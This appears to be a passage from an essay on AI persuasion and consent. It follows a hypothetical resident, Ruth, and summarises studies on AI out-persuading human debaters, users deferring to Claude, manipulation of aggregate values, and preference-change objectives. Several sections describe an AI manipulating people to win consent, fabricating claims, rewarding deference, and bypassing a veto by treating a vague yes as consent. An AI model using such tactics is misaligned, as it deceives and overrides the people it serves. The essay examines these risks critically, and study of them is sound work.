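The debaters included four world champions. They had chosen the issues themselves, spent about eight paid hours preparing, and could win up to £1,000. Among participants who initially opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human, depending on the group of persuaders.

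In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised funds for the charity. Compared with a conversation about something else, the AI raised the average donation by 21p and the canvassers by 7p.

The AI's advantage seems to come mostly from how much information it can supply. It wrote about 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters took 95 seconds to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited it to roughly human speed and length, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and did no better than the coached debaters. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones, and participants were very bad at noticing when their partner made things up.

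### How long the effects last

In the 2025 study, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again, typically ten months after the political conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months after the first. The researchers hadn't preregistered this follow-up, but the decline is large enough to be hard to dismiss.

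This decline in the conversation's effect would help Ruth only if she could still change her answer. An AI that needs her consent only once could ask right after the conversation, when the effect is greatest.

These experiments show that current models can out-argue experts in a short written conversation about public policy, and can persuade people to give up some of a £1 bonus. The participants were paid volunteers talking to strangers, and nobody asked them to consent to anything about their own lives. Ruth might be harder to persuade about her mornings, because she knows a great deal about them and the AI's lead was smaller among people who knew more about the issue. Even after talking to an AI, about half of those who had opposed the position still didn't support it.

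Claims about much more capable models go beyond this evidence. If the 2025 trend holds, a hundredfold increase in computing power would add only about 3 points. Better training might add more, since two versions of GPT-4o of about the same size differed by 3.5 points. There may also be a limit to how far anyone can be persuaded in a conversation.

But a capable AI wouldn't have to rely on one conversation. It might talk to Ruth every day for a year, or rearrange her parcel deliveries and her friend's shifts. None of these experiments tested such methods. The argument for expecting a more capable system to be far more effective is that it would find more methods. That seems plausible, but nobody has measured how large the difference would be.

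### People who hand over their judgment

Some users don't need persuading, because they ask an assistant to decide for them. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used AI to classify 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for three kinds of risk:

- The assistant might distort the user's beliefs, for example by confirming a delusion.
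- The user might leave moral judgments to it.
- The user might leave it to make decisions or take actions that ought to reflect her own values.

Severe cases were rare. The first kind appeared in 0.076% of conversations, and the other two were rarer still. But when moderate cases are included, about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried at least one of these risks, compared with under 1% of those about software development. Some users asked for complete romantic messages and apparently sent them word for word. A few later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me".

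Most of these figures measure the potential for harm. The researchers found signs that users had acted on distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and against their own values in 0.018%. They found no confirmed case of a distorted moral judgment. The true rates are probably higher, since someone who regrets following an assistant's advice may never tell it. The researchers also saw only single conversations on one company's service, and relied on a model to rate them. Asking for guidance isn't necessarily harmful, as patients routinely ask their doctors for it.

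Users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with moderate or severe risk. If developers train a model on that approval, they may reward it for encouraging people to defer, much as the recommender earned a higher score by creating a believer. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge another explanation, that many people want to defer. Risky conversations also became more common among those users rated between late 2024 and late 2025, but the cause is unclear, partly because the kind of people who give feedback may have changed.

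Ruth might ask the town's AI whether to consent to its plans. This is a problem because she would be taking advice from the system that needs her consent.

### Changing whose preferences count

Someone who can't change Ruth's mind might instead change how the AI counts her preferences. *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics* (Baum, 2024) examines ways to influence an AI that follows society's combined values. The AI's designers have to decide whose values count, how to find out what they are, and how to combine them. People can exploit each decision while the designers are building the AI or after it is running.

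If the AI follows the values of everyone currently alive, a person who wants a different result has a reason to kill those who disagree. Baum imagines one country that spends its money on building such an AI and another that spends it on weapons. The second country kills everyone in the first, and the AI then follows the survivors' values. Less violent ways to change the result include discouraging opponents from voting, asking loaded questions, and spreading propaganda. If AI systems counted as members of society, someone could make millions of copies of one that favors the result they want.

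A personal veto protects Ruth from some of this, because a million new residents who disliked dressing gowns couldn't remove it. To get around it, they would have to get the AI to stop treating her as able to consent, perhaps by having her declared incapable and letting her sister answer for her. The AI could also bypass the veto by asking whether she would like to feel better in the mornings and recording her yes as consent to an eight o'clock start.

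Baum uses "manipulation" for any action that shifts society's combined values in the direction the actor wants, so the term covers both genocide and teaching ethics. Designers need some standard for which influences are acceptable. They can't get it from society's combined values, because those values depend on which influences the designers allow. For example, a rule that counts the values of everyone alive doesn't by itself forbid killing opponents, since the dead are no longer counted. The objection to killing them has to come from the law or from some other ethical principle.

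### Consent fixed in advance

Ruth could record her wishes before the AI starts work, and the AI could ignore any later change of mind. This rule would have protected the man from the recommender, because his original preferences assign a value of −300 to three days of conspiracy content.

But it would also preserve whatever she happened to want on that date. If the man had already been a believer, an AI that followed his original wishes would keep him a believer and try to convert him back if he began to doubt. Carroll and colleagues also describe Alice, who tells her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food and later asks it for fast food. If the assistant refuses, it respects her earlier decision but overrides her present one.

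An AI that follows a person's original wishes may still try to influence that person. Suppose Derek longs to be a poet but hasn't pursued it. His assistant motivates him to become one, and he then finds that he hates the life. If the assistant still follows his original ambition, it will keep encouraging him to write.

A compromise would be to let Ruth withdraw consent at any time but make it harder for her to give it. If she consented by mistake early on, she could then reverse it without much risk. This wouldn't help if the AI tried to persuade her to withdraw, for example from a reminder service that she needed but that was inconvenient for the AI.

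### Waiting periods and independent advice

A waiting period could make it harder to obtain consent through persuasion. Suppose Ruth's support for an eight o'clock start is 40 out of 100, and she would consent at 50. If a conversation raises her support by 12.9 points, she consents that afternoon. If about 40% of that effect remains after a month, her support is back to about 45, and she says no. The 12.9 points and the 40% are averages from different studies of political opinions, so this example is only an illustration, but it suggests that waiting would undo much of the short-term persuasion.

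The AI would have to stop trying to influence her during the month. If it talked to her every day, it would have more time to persuade her. Waiting would do little about slow influence. If the parcels had already led Ruth to join the walking group and make friends there, she might still want to get up early a year later.

Ruth could also take advice from someone independent. Her adviser would face a system that can make dozens of claims in the time a person takes to write a few messages, and even elite debaters didn't match it after coaching. The town could limit the length and speed of the AI's messages, which removed its advantage in the experiment. But each participant in that experiment heard only one side, so it doesn't show what happens when an adviser answers the AI directly. A friend Ruth trusts might also do better than a stranger, but nobody tested this.

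Another AI could advise her, but it would need to be about as capable as the first, for the same reasons as when delegates bargain. It would also need to come from a different supplier. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that companies can decide which positions their models will argue for, so two assistants from one company might share a blind spot about dressing gowns.

### What she would have wanted without the AI

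The AI could instead follow the preferences Ruth would have had if it had never acted. Nudging her all spring would then gain it nothing, because it would have to discount the change the nudges caused. But nobody can observe those preferences, so somebody has to estimate them. If the AI makes the estimate, it may have a reason to get it wrong. Extrapolating her wishes raises a similar problem.

The method would also discard changes that Ruth has good reason to keep. Suppose the AI tells her that she has to take her new medicine with breakfast at eight, and she asks it to help her get up. Without the AI, she wouldn't have known when to take it and would have wanted to stay in the garden until noon. An AI that followed that preference would refuse to help her.

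A stricter rule would forbid any action by the AI that changes how a person's preferences develop. Carroll and colleagues find that in most of their examples this leaves the AI with nothing to do. They also consider letting the AI act only if every version of the person would like the result at least as much as if it did nothing. That protects the man from conspiracy theories, but it also stops the personal trainer from suggesting a run. Each of the eight objectives they compare either risks unwanted influence or can make the AI too cautious to be much use.

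### Telling learning from manipulation

The medicine case is easy to accept because the information is true and relevant, and Ruth could check it with a pharmacist. But truth isn't enough in general, because an AI could give her forty accurate facts about the benefits of early rising and leave out all the drawbacks. If people respond to the number of claims, as the persuasion experiments suggest, this might work quite well.

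Ruth could set rules for how the AI may influence her, using what Franklin and colleagues call preference-change preferences. She might allow it to answer her questions and warn her about dangers to her health, but forbid it to arrange deliveries or visits in order to change her habits. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their model can't express such preferences directly, and suggest extending it to let people score the change from one frame of mind to another.

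As with prices, enforcing such rules would require knowing the AI's reasons. Ruth would also have to write the rules before the AI began to influence her, so they could go out of date like any other advance consent. But she might need to revise them less often than her views on getting up.
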